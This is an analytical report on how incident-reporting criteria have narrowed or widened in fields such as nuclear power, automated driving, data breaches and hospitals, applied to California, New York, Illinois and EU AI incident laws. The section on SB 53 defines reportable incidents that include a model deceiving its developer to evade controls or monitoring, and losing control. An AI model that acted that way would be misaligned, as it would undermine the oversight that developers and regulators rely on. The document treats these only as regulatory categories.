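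In 2024, the operator of a Connecticut nuclear plant notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours. This structure helps keep radiation in if the reactor core melts, but nothing suggested that the core was about to melt. The US National Institutes of Health requires laboratories that work with genetically engineered organisms to report an escape from containment, such as a spill, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

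The argument is strongest for harms too severe to learn about by experience. If the first reportable event could kill thousands of people, a rule that requires reports only after harm occurs can help prevent only later disasters. The argument is weaker where it assumes that technologies with similar worst cases have similar warning signs. Engineers understand fairly well how a broken cooling system could lead to a meltdown, but they know much less about which small AI failures could lead to a catastrophe. Ortega's comparison also shows what regulators require but doesn't measure how many accidents those requirements have prevented.

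Ortega wants precursors to be clearly defined, and criticises the OECD's definition of a serious hazard for covering any event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. If a developer learns that someone plans to use its model to flood a water company's computers with traffic, staff without expertise in water systems may not know whether the definition applies. Ortega would instead require a report when an event weakens a claim in the developer's safety argument but admits that this gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. To counter this, the government could review each argument and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But a broad claim brings back much of the vagueness, and Ortega does not say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" one.

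Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for tracking AI near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries' policies, and one of its six tests of incident reporting is whether it covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors.

### A short list that doesn't wait for harm

Supporters of narrow criteria can accept most of this and still keep the list of reportable events short. The law could select events by how much harm they could have caused, name a few that firms must report before any harm occurs, and leave the rest to voluntary reporting.

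Judging incidents by their potential severity removes much of the noise. The safety professionals' article compares two broken feet, one from stepping on a rock in a car park and the other from a forklift. They look identical in an injury log, but only the forklift could easily have killed someone. The researchers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time when they used written rules to make this judgment. However, a company judging its own incidents would have a reason to rate their potential severity lower than independent researchers would.

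Requiring firms to report only events with serious potential may not remove enough noise by itself. If 21% of the 10,000 events in the hypothetical industry had serious potential and firms reported all of them, the agency would receive 2,100 reports. At four hours each, these would take 8,400 hours to read, 900 more than its five analysts have. At the seven companies, the share of minor injuries with serious potential ranged from 10% to 36%, so the workload could be anywhere from about 4,000 to 14,400 hours.

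A list of named events is easier to control. The three conditions for immediate escalation in the test by Gomez and colleagues would be a natural start. But if the listed events are as rare as disasters, the agency will again go years without reports. The list therefore also needs some more frequent events, such as an agent getting past a control meant to stop it.

Voluntary channels suit the most trivial near misses. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a nurse describes picking up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, noticing and putting it back. She says nurses "would drown in paperwork" if they had to report every case like that. Wei and Heim also see voluntary systems as a way to fill the gaps that mandatory thresholds leave. They found broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

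But voluntary channels miss a lot. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, found that 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the previous year. Only 31% of those nurses had formally reported one. Some of the unreported cases were probably as minor as the bag of fluid, but others may have involved the wrong patient or the wrong operation. Near misses of that kind belong on the mandatory list if they could reveal the cause of a disaster.

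Continuous harm needs a separate solution because it involves no particular event that a firm could list or report voluntarily. Regular statistics would cover it without adding much work. If 20 developers each sent the agency a set of agreed figures every quarter, the agency would receive 80 more reports a year, however many conversations the figures covered.

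## How reporting criteria changed over time in other fields

The advice to start narrow depends on the prediction that someone will widen the criteria later. Bommasani and colleagues give one example of such widening, California's breach-notification law. They also warn in the same study that early policy choices can "create enduring path dependencies", and a short initial list of reportable events could easily be one of those choices.

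Regulators of nuclear plants, automated cars, payments and personal data began with broad reporting criteria and have since narrowed them or proposed doing so. Rules on workplace injuries and network security, and American states' rules on data breaches, began with narrower criteria and widened, although the workplace rule took 44 years to reach its present form. For American hospitals, a national committee proposed a planned sequence of criteria. Two states chose opposite designs and have kept them for about 20 years.

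### Nuclear plants: fewer reports, more warning signs

In the 1970s, each American nuclear plant had its own list of reportable events, written into the technical specifications attached to its licence. An NRC study later screened about 19,400 of the resulting reports, covering 1969 to 1979, for accident precursors. An event counted as a precursor if it disabled a function needed to control an accident, weakened more than one such function, or was an unusual event that could start an accident, such as a total loss of outside power. Just over 500 reports, about 3%, qualified.

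In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at 9% power and was not seriously damaged. In March 1979 much the same sequence caused the worst accident in American nuclear power, melting about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island that was close to full power. The NRC knew about the Ohio event, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Broader reporting criteria would not have helped, because the Ohio event had been reported and the failure came afterward.

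After the accident, the NRC first planned to collect more data. In 1980 it proposed requiring utilities to contribute to a database of component failures that had been voluntary, and then merging the database with the event reports. Utilities objected. In June 1981 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, took over the database and said it would judge its member utilities partly on whether they contributed. The NRC dropped the merger and wrote a narrower rule for significant events. It said it was relaxing the requirements because it expected utilities to support the database, and warned that it might regulate if they did not.

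The NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983) took effect in January 1984 and replaced the plants' separate lists of reportable events. It exempted failures of single components that had a working backup. The draft had covered any release of radioactivity that forced staff to leave a room. Utilities pointed out that small spills and disturbed dust do this fairly often, so the final version covered only releases that seriously hampered safety work, such as one that forced staff to leave the main control room.

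The same rule widened other criteria. Plants now had to write a full report on every unplanned reactor trip (an emergency shutdown). INPO counted an average of 55 trips a month and calculated that this would add 660 reports a year. The NRC kept the requirement because it held that safety systems should not have to act often. It also set a lower reporting threshold for radioactive releases from reactors than its general radiation rules did, because even a small release could reveal a breakdown in a plant's controls. Each report had to describe how much worse the event could have been under other credible conditions. For an event at 15% power, the plant had to consider the same event at 100%, a comparison that had mattered at Davis-Besse.

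According to Stello (1983), *Minutes of CRGR Meeting Number 32*, the NRC's staff expected the rule to cut the number of reports each plant filed from about 59 a year to about 22, a fall of 63%. They expected the time each plant spent writing them to fall much less, from 1,475 hours a year to 1,100, which works out to 50 hours per report instead of 25. The NRC was asking for fewer and much better reports, so most of the time saved by filing fewer would go into improving each one.

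Commenters disagreed about whether the draft rule was narrower. Five thought it would greatly increase their work, and two expected it to reduce the number of reports significantly. A rule that drops some triggers and adds others can be narrower for one plant and broader for another, depending on which kinds of event each plant has.

### Measuring the effect of a narrower rule

In October 1992, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped requiring reports of certain false activations of less important safety equipment, mostly ventilation systems. Its staff had reviewed several hundred reactor-years of experience (years of operation added up across plants) and concluded that they learned almost nothing from these events. They expected the change to reduce the number of reports by 5–10%.

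Taylor (1994), in *Experience with the 1992 Rule Change on Power Reactor Event Reporting Requirements*, compared the year before the change with the year after. Reports fell 23%, from about 1,875 to about 1,450. But they had already been falling by almost 10% a year, partly because plants had learned to avoid some kinds of event and fewer new plants were opening. To separate the rule's effect from this trend, Taylor looked at reports of safety-system activations, which fell by about 270. The trend would have accounted for about 70 of those, leaving 200 attributable to the new rule, or 11% of all reports in the year before the change.

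Each report cost a plant $2,600 to prepare and the NRC $1,000 to process, so the change saved plants about $520,000 a year and the NRC about $200,000. The drop in activations was concentrated in the exempted systems, which makes the estimate more credible. Taylor also concluded that the change did not harm the NRC's ability to protect the public, but this is the agency's judgment of its own rule after 18 months.

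Plants also largely stopped sending the exempted reports, which made up under 1% of the following year's total. When the FDA narrowed its rule in 2010, by contrast, drug companies kept sending reports that the rule no longer required. The NRC's exemption named particular systems, so a plant could check whether it applied, whereas a drug company had to judge whether a drug had caused an illness. The NRC had also acknowledged in 1983 that plants using engineering judgment could reasonably reach different answers, and that its enforcement should allow for this. Either difference could explain why the NRC's change worked better.

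The NRC narrowed the criteria again in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000). Plants no longer had to report every condition outside the assumptions used in their design. Many of these conditions had little bearing on safety. The NRC expected written reports to fall by 270 to 1,130 a year, and telephone reports by 180 to 1,220 (*Agency information collection activities*).

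Most of the utilities that commented supported the aim but opposed the NRC's plan to replace the term "engineered safety feature" with a fixed list of systems. The old rule covered the activation of "any engineered safety feature", and each plant's own safety documents determined which systems qualified. The utilities argued that plants differ in design and that a common list would burden some of them with extra reports.

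The NRC found that the labels were a poor guide to risk. Several plants did not apply the label to their emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the grid fails, but most applied it to the ventilation in their fuel storage buildings. The fixed list included the generators and left out the ventilation, so some plants had to report more of the events that mattered for safety, although the industry as a whole reported fewer events. Consistent reports also let the NRC estimate how reliable each kind of equipment was.

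The NRC could choose which reporting requirements to cut in 1992 and 2000 because it had already read the resulting reports and could tell which kinds were useless. A regulator that starts with narrow criteria needs some other source of information before it can widen them, since it hasn't received the reports that would show which excluded events are useful to know about.

### Crashes of automated cars

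American rules on automated driving are a closer parallel for AI, because they concern new software that changes quickly. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). An amendment that August changed how companies submitted reports but, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting*, left the criteria substantively the same.

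NHTSA's order required the broadest reporting for the newest technology. For automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, companies had to report every crash on a public road if the system was in use in the 30 seconds before it. For "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays attentive, they had to report only the more serious crashes.

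NHTSA amended the order again in 2023 and more substantially in 2025. The stated aim of the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), is to keep the safety benefits of reporting "while reducing unnecessary burdens". Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one (Mayer Brown, 2025). They also no longer have to report a crash that another company involved has already reported (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). Both changes reduce paperwork without causing any crash to go unreported.

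Two other changes do remove crashes from the reporting requirement. A Level 2 crash used to be reportable if a vehicle had to be towed. That criterion now applies only to automated systems, so a Level 2 crash is reportable only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated systems, a minor crash is now reportable only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or it struck another vehicle or object. In practice, this mainly drops cases in which another driver lightly bumps an automated car.

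The second change is a good cut because it removes events that probably reveal little about the software. The first is harder to defend on that ground, since a crash that disables a car may reveal a fault in the assistance system even if nobody needed hospital treatment. The NHTSA order gives no estimate of how many reports either change would remove, or how many of those would have been useful.

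Companies' compliance has probably affected the data at least as much as the criteria have. In 2024 Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, agreed to pay $1.5 million after its reports on a 2023 crash omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The crash was severe enough to meet almost any reporting threshold. One of the incoming president's transition teams had reportedly recommended scrapping the reporting order. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but said that the amendment did not meaningfully address underreporting.

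The order is temporary, and the 2025 version runs for three years. The time limit forces NHTSA to reconsider the criteria but also gives opponents a regular chance to end them. In March 2026 the agency invited comments on renewing the federal approval it needs to collect the reports. It received fourteen, again including one from Consumer Reports (2026), before asking for three more years of approval.

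NHTSA has also considered a permanent rule that could reverse part of the trimming. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, the agency planned to consider expanding the range of reportable incidents and requiring companies to disclose how many vehicles they operate and how far those vehicles travel. Without the distances, nobody can tell whether crashes rose because the cars became more dangerous or just more common. If crashes rose from 20 in one million miles to 30 in three million, the reports alone would show an increase even though the crash rate had halved.

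### European payments and personal data

Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on payment incidents, which applied from January 2018, a bank or payment firm had to report an incident that reached the higher threshold on one measure of impact or the lower threshold on three. The lower threshold for affected transactions included a value above €100,000, which a large bank can exceed within minutes of a fault.

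The authority found that it was receiving many reports of operational faults with little impact. Its revised guidelines, published in 2021 and applied from 2022, raised the lower value to €500,000 and the higher one from €5 million to €15 million. For many faults, they also added a minimum duration of one hour. The authority added a new criterion for breaches of network or information security because it thought the old criteria missed some cyberattacks. These changes were similar to those at the nuclear plants, where the regulator also removed routine faults and added an event that might signal a more serious problem.

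The payment firms also got more time to report. The first version of the guidelines required an initial report within four hours of detecting an incident. The second started the four hours when the firm classified the incident as major, and allowed up to 24 hours for that classification. A firm that has to report before it understands a fault will report some faults that turn out to be trivial, so a longer deadline can reduce such reports even if the thresholds stay the same. DORA took over the reporting of these incidents in January 2025, so the revised guidelines can be observed over only three years.

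The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) started with very broad reporting criteria. Since May 2018, organisations have had 72 hours to notify their data protection authority of a breach of personal data, unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people. They must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. An organisation that emails a customer list to the wrong company might have to notify the authority but not the customers.

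In Britain, then still in the EU, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) received about 14,000 breach notifications in roughly the first year of the General Data Protection Regulation, compared with about 3,300 the year before. More than 82% of the cases it closed needed no action from the organisation, and fewer than 0.5% led to a fine or an improvement plan. Its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said in September 2018 that about a third of the 500 weekly calls to its breach line came from organisations that decided they did not need to report after talking to ICO staff.

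These figures suggest that organisations were reporting defensively, since GDPR had just made the possible fines much larger and whether a breach must be reported depends on a judgment about risk. A report that needs no action can still be useful, because the organisation may have already fixed the problem and the authority may have learned that a particular kind of attack was spreading. The telephone line helped by stopping some weak reports before anyone wrote them.

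In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrower criteria for reporting breaches in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Organisations would have to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to cause a *high* risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. They would report through a single portal that also served other EU laws. The Commission's main reason was to reduce the burden on business. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change.

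Under the proposed higher threshold, an organisation would have to notify the authority of a breach only when it also had to notify the people affected. This would be simpler, but it would remove a useful check. Under the current rule, an authority can read a report of a breach that the organisation considered moderate, decide that the risk is high, and order the organisation to warn people. If the organisation made the same mistake under the proposed rule, neither the authority nor the public would hear about the breach. GDPR already requires organisations to keep an internal record of every breach, so an authority could look for such mistakes by sampling those records.

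### How long a narrow rule can stay narrow

In the United States, the criteria for reporting workplace injuries widened in stages. From 1971, employers had to notify the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 48 hours if an accident killed a worker or put at least five in hospital. In 1994 OSHA lowered the hospitalisation threshold to three workers and shortened the deadline to eight hours. In 2015 it began requiring employers to report the hospitalisation of a single worker, or any amputation or loss of an eye, within 24 hours. Before that change, employers did not have to notify OSHA when a machine crushed one worker's hand, even if it happened every year.

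OSHA's head, David Michaels, evaluated the first year in a 2016 report. Employers had reported 10,388 severe injuries, including 7,636 hospitalisations and 2,644 amputations, or almost 30 a day. OSHA could not inspect every workplace, so it usually asked employers to investigate the accident themselves and explain how they would prevent another. This allowed the agency to widen the criteria without a matching increase in inspections, but it had to trust the employers' investigations.

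Michaels explained the change by saying that when OSHA investigated a death, it had often found that the same workplace had already had several serious injuries. The new reports gave the agency a chance to act earlier. The evaluation gives examples of employers who fixed dangerous machinery after a report, but it does not estimate how many injuries the rule prevented.

Judging by workers' compensation claims, OSHA also thought that employers might have failed to report half or more of the severe injuries. An amputation is clear, serious and hard to conceal from the worker's colleagues, so this result weakens the claim that short lists of severe events produce comprehensive reports. Michaels suspected that many small and medium-sized employers did not know they had to report. Large AI developers would have less excuse for not knowing about a similar duty, but the thousands of businesses that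 build on their models might well be unaware of it.

The EU widened its rules on network security faster. Its first directive, adopted in 2016, applied mainly to "operators of essential services" in sectors such as energy, transport and health, and to a few kinds of digital service. Both groups had to report incidents with a significant or substantial impact on the service. Each member state decided which operators counted, so the law's scope varied widely between countries. When the European Commission reviewed the lists in 2019, one country had identified 20 operators and another 10,897.

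NIS2, adopted in 2022, replaced most of those national choices with a common rule based on sector and size. It extended the duty to many more sectors, including waste management, food and parts of manufacturing. It also covered incidents that could cause disruption, not just those that had. The Commission had wanted to require reports of significant cyber threats that could have led to an incident, but the final law made reports of threats and near misses voluntary. Most of the expansion therefore concerned who had to report.

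The first directive helped by including a review clause, which required the Commission to report on how the directive was working. The Commission's reviews documented the differences that NIS2 was meant to remove. The Commission found these differences by comparing national lists and consulting those involved. It could not have learned from incident reports which organisations the law had wrongly left out. The wider criteria in NIS2 have not yet had a clean test, because most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting it into national law.

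### American breach laws

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003. It required organisations to tell people when someone had obtained their names together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or a financial account number and the code needed to use it. Legislators later added medical and health-insurance information, online passwords, biometric data such as fingerprints, passport numbers and genetic data. Since 2012, organisations have also had to send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice if a breach affects more than 500 Californians.

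These amendments support the claim that narrow laws can widen, but California widened the types of event covered and never had to lower a severity threshold. The first version was narrow because it covered only a few kinds of data. Unlike a law limited to disasters, it applied to a breach of even one person's record, whether or not anyone had suffered fraud. Public notices also helped keep the subject in front of legislators, which confidential reports to an agency would not do.

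Other states copied the law, and by 2018 all 50 had one. They adopted different provisions at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a provision with similar states that did not yet have it. In an early study published in 2011, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

The legal scholar Aniket Kesari used consumer complaints to study the laws in more detail. He compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose complaints had previously followed a similar path. If complaints then fell in that state but not in the mix, the law was a plausible cause. His estimates include falls in complaints of 10.1% and 13.1%.

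In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari examined the effects of different provisions separately. A basic requirement to notify consumers had little effect on reports of identity theft, but also requiring firms to notify a state regulator reduced those reports by about 10%. Laws that made no exception for low-risk breaches were followed by about 4% more reports. One explanation is that people who receive many trivial notices stop reading them and miss the important ones.

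This is some of the best evidence in favour of a threshold, because it concerns harm to the public and has a comparison group. It applies less directly to reports that only a regulator reads, because an agency with staff or software can sort 5,000 reports, while a consumer can't easily sort ten letters about harmless breaches. The exception Kesari studied also usually excludes breaches that are unlikely to cause harm, which sets a much lower threshold for reporting than death or disaster.

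Complaints are an imperfect measure of identity theft. A notice may lead a victim to discover a fraud and complain about it, which would make a useful law look harmful. This effect could explain some of the 4% increase. It would also mean that the falls of 10.1% and 13.1% understate the benefit.

### Minnesota's short list and Pennsylvania's long one

In 1999, the Institute of Medicine committee that studied medical error proposed that states first require hospitals to report events that led to death or serious harm, and eventually extend the requirement to clinics and other places that provide care. More organisations would have to report over time, but reporting of minor errors would remain voluntary permanently. The proposal is therefore a poor precedent for starting with a high severity threshold and then lowering it.

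Congress never created the national mandatory system, so there was none to extend in the second stage of the committee's plan. Instead, Congress passed a law in 2005 that encouraged voluntary, confidential reporting and left mandatory reporting to the states.

Minnesota came closest to the committee's first stage. In 2003 it became the first state to require hospitals to report any of 27 events listed by the National Quality Forum, a standards body. Most involve death or serious injury, but a few, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, must be reported even if the patient recovers fully. The hospital must investigate the cause and send the state a plan to prevent a repeat, and the state publishes the number of events at each hospital.

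The first public report, covering about 15 months, listed 99 events and 20 deaths. The total reached 312 in 2008, after the state broadened the definitions of falls and pressure sores, and has since passed 500 a year. That is still few enough for someone to read every report and check every plan. The list of reportable events has grown only from 27 to 29 in two decades. Hospitals also became better at recognising what they had to report, so the rise in reports doesn't show that care became worse.

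Pennsylvania chose the opposite approach in 2002. Its hospitals must report both serious events, which harm patients, and "incidents", which could have harmed them but did not. The system opened in 2004 and now receives well over 200,000 reports a year, the vast majority about events that did no harm. Adjusted for population, that is very roughly 200 times as many reports as Minnesota receives.

Pennsylvania has avoided some of the problems that broad criteria might cause by sending reports to different agencies depending on severity. Hospitals report serious events to both the state health department, which can penalise them, and the Patient Safety Authority, which can't. They report harmless incidents only to the Authority, whose analysts search the reports for patterns and publish advice. So although the law requires hospitals to report near misses, they have little to fear from doing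 so.

One such report led hospitals in several states to agree on common wristband colours. In 2005, staff at a Pennsylvania hospital almost failed to revive a patient because a nurse had put a yellow band on the patient's wrist. Yellow meant "do not resuscitate" at that hospital, but at a nearby hospital where the nurse also worked, it meant that staff should not take blood from that arm. A colleague noticed the mistake in time. The Authority surveyed other hospitals, found that they used colours in conflicting ways, and published a warning. Nobody was hurt in the incident, so a reporting rule limited to death and serious harm would not have covered it.

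A single success among millions of reports doesn't show that the system is worth its cost. Advocates of Minnesota's system could point to the investigations that followed its serious events, and the report totals can't show which state's patients are safer. But Pennsylvania's system has survived for more than 20 years, so broad mandatory criteria do not inevitably overwhelm an agency. Minnesota's history also shows that a short list of reportable events can be stable and useful without later being expanded into a broader one.

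### Comparing the cases

| Regime | First criteria | Later change | Stated reason | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Broad, and different at each plant | Narrowed in 1983, 1992 and 2000, with some triggers added | Minor events had little safety value | About 200 fewer reports a year from the 1992 change |
| US automated driving | All crashes of automated systems, serious ones for Level 2 | Some minor crashes and Level 2 tow-aways dropped in 2025 | Less burden | No estimate in the order |
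| EU payment incidents | Low value thresholds | Values raised in 2021, security measure added | Too many faults with little impact | Only three years before DORA took over |
| EU data breaches | Any breach unless risk is unlikely | High-risk threshold proposed in 2025 | Less burden | None until the change takes effect |
| US workplace injuries | Death, or five workers in hospital | Three in 1994, one in 2015 | Warnings before deaths went unheard | 10,388 reports in the first year, perhaps half or fewer of those due |
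| EU network security | Significant incidents at selected operators | More sectors and potential disruption, from 2022 | Countries applied the law unevenly | Too early to isolate |
| US state breach laws | A few kinds of personal data | More data types, and notice to regulators in some states | New kinds of data put people at risk | Falls in complaints of 10.1% and 13.1% in Kesari's studies |
| Minnesota hospitals | 27 named events | 29 events, some definitions broadened | Updates to the national list | 99 events in the first report, later over 500 a year |
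| Pennsylvania hospitals | Harm and near misses | Still broad | – | Over 200,000 reports a year, no comparison of patient safety |

These cases are a non-random sample of regimes that lasted long enough to leave a record. A reporting law that collapsed in its second year, or a proposal that failed because it was too broad, would be less likely to appear among them, so they may make both narrow and broad criteria look safer than they are. They also come from rich countries with established regulators, which a new AI office may not resemble.

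Changes in scope usually coincided with other changes. When OSHA widened its criteria in 2015, it also raised the usual penalty for failing to report from $1,000 to as much as $7,000. NIS2 widened its scope, increased fines and shortened deadlines. Britain's breach reports quadrupled when GDPR introduced both a new duty and much higher penalties, so the increase can't be attributed to the broad trigger alone. Staffing and software also changed over the same years.

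The stated reasons also deserve some caution, since an agency that narrows a rule will usually say that the lost reports were unimportant. Of these regulators, only the NRC published figures showing how it separated the effect of the rule from an existing trend, and those figures measure reports avoided and money saved. To find out whether the narrower rule missed anything important, the NRC would have had to keep collecting some of the exempted reports, perhaps from a random tenth of plants, and check whether any contained a warning.

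## What AI reporting laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report severe incidents, and all three define a reportable incident in almost the same words. The European Union's definition covers a single death but leaves out near misses. The US has no equivalent federal law, but in October 2026 a White House task force told developers to report incidents.

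### California's four kinds of incident

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

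- **Weights:** someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** a loss of control over the model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

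A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

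The 50-person threshold therefore doesn't apply to every reportable incident. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt as a result, the developer must report it. But the clauses on weights and loss of control don't cover property damage. If the model instead destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody, neither clause would apply, and the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold.

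It is less clear whether the catastrophe clause would cover that case. A developer will probably argue that the harm itself must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. One could also argue that a smaller harm is enough if the danger was that large, and the act does say it "shall be liberally construed".

The weights clause has a more serious weakness. It requires a report only if the theft led to an injury, which is the fact the developer of a stolen model is least likely to learn.

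Sidhu and colleagues note that only the deception clause can require a report before anyone is hurt. The agent must deceive its developer, so openly switching off a monitor or lying to a customer would not count. The deception must also demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, which hiding a trivial shortcut may not do. The clause exempts deception only during tests for that behavior, so deception during other tests could still be reportable.

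The invented hospital's loss of 40,000 appointment records would fall outside the definition, because nobody was injured, the financial loss was far below $1 billion, and the agent deceived no one. The developer would therefore have nothing to report. The hospital and the vendor would have no duty under the act even if the incident met the definition.

### Who must report in California, and when

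Every frontier developer, even a start-up, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies.

The threshold of 10^26 operations also exempts models that reach the same capabilities with less computing power. The act encourages developers to report incidents involving these models but does not require them to.

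The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act applies the 24-hour rule only to critical safety incidents, although *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes it as covering "any accident" that poses such a risk. If someone stole a model's weights to build a weapon but had not yet hurt anyone, the theft would not meet the act's clause on model weights, so the 24-hour rule would not apply.

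A report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. That discretion keeps the workload low, but the office may miss harms that users notice first.

SB 53 is broad in one respect, since it covers unreleased models. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials could learn from these summaries about a growing danger even in a year without reportable incidents. However, developers choose how to assess the risk and can propose a different schedule.

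By January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, for example, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it. The review does not include "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", and only the legislature can change the definitions. The California report on frontier policy had suggested letting the agency in charge expand the scope itself.

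From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If no incident qualifies, the summary will give legislators little reason to change anything.

### New York and Illinois copied the definition

New York's legislature first passed a broader reporting trigger. Its original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would also have had to report certain events before any harm occurred, including the theft of model weights and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if those events gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

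Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that legislators would pass separately, according to Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. The amended version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's four kinds of incident and its definition of catastrophic risk, so New York narrowed its criteria before it had received any reports.

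Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definitions. Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York and Illinois changed the reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Both states kept California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

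Suppose a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured on 1 March. By 3 March the developer has good reason to believe that the model was responsible, and on 20 March its investigation confirms this. New York and Illinois would require a report by 6 March. California's deadline would be 18 March if the developer "discovered" the incident on 3 March, but 4 April if discovery requires confirmation. A developer that operates in all three states will have to prepare its report by the earliest deadline, so California's longer one will soon matter little to it.

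All three deadlines depend on what the developer knows. A developer that takes six months to notice an injury can still report on time, so a strict deadline gives it no reason to monitor its models more closely. Illinois addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act's section on safety frameworks. Developers must write and follow these frameworks, which have to explain how the developer identifies critical safety incidents.

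New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the system. If reports increase, the agencies can raise money for more analysts without asking taxpayers. Both states can seek penalties from a large developer of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones.

New York and Illinois have also made the reporting trigger easier to reconsider than California has. From January 2028, New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, must publish an annual report that includes any recommended updates to the law. Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same by January 2029. Neither review is limited to which companies the law covers.

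New York's office can also write its own rules. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would improve safety and transparency. Its examples are information about what followed a critical safety incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of developers' safety frameworks. These add detail to existing duties, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the office could try to add a new kind of reportable event, such as the theft of model weights without an injury. A developer could object that legislators had deliberately removed that trigger.

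### The EU's serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
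- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to require a report, even if the AI system caused it indirectly. The clause on fundamental rights has no severity threshold, so a hiring system that unlawfully discriminated against one applicant could qualify. But every item on the list covers only outcomes that have already occurred. Even if a regulator treated the hospital's booking system as critical infrastructure, the disruption would not qualify as irreversible, because staff restored the records in 30 hours.

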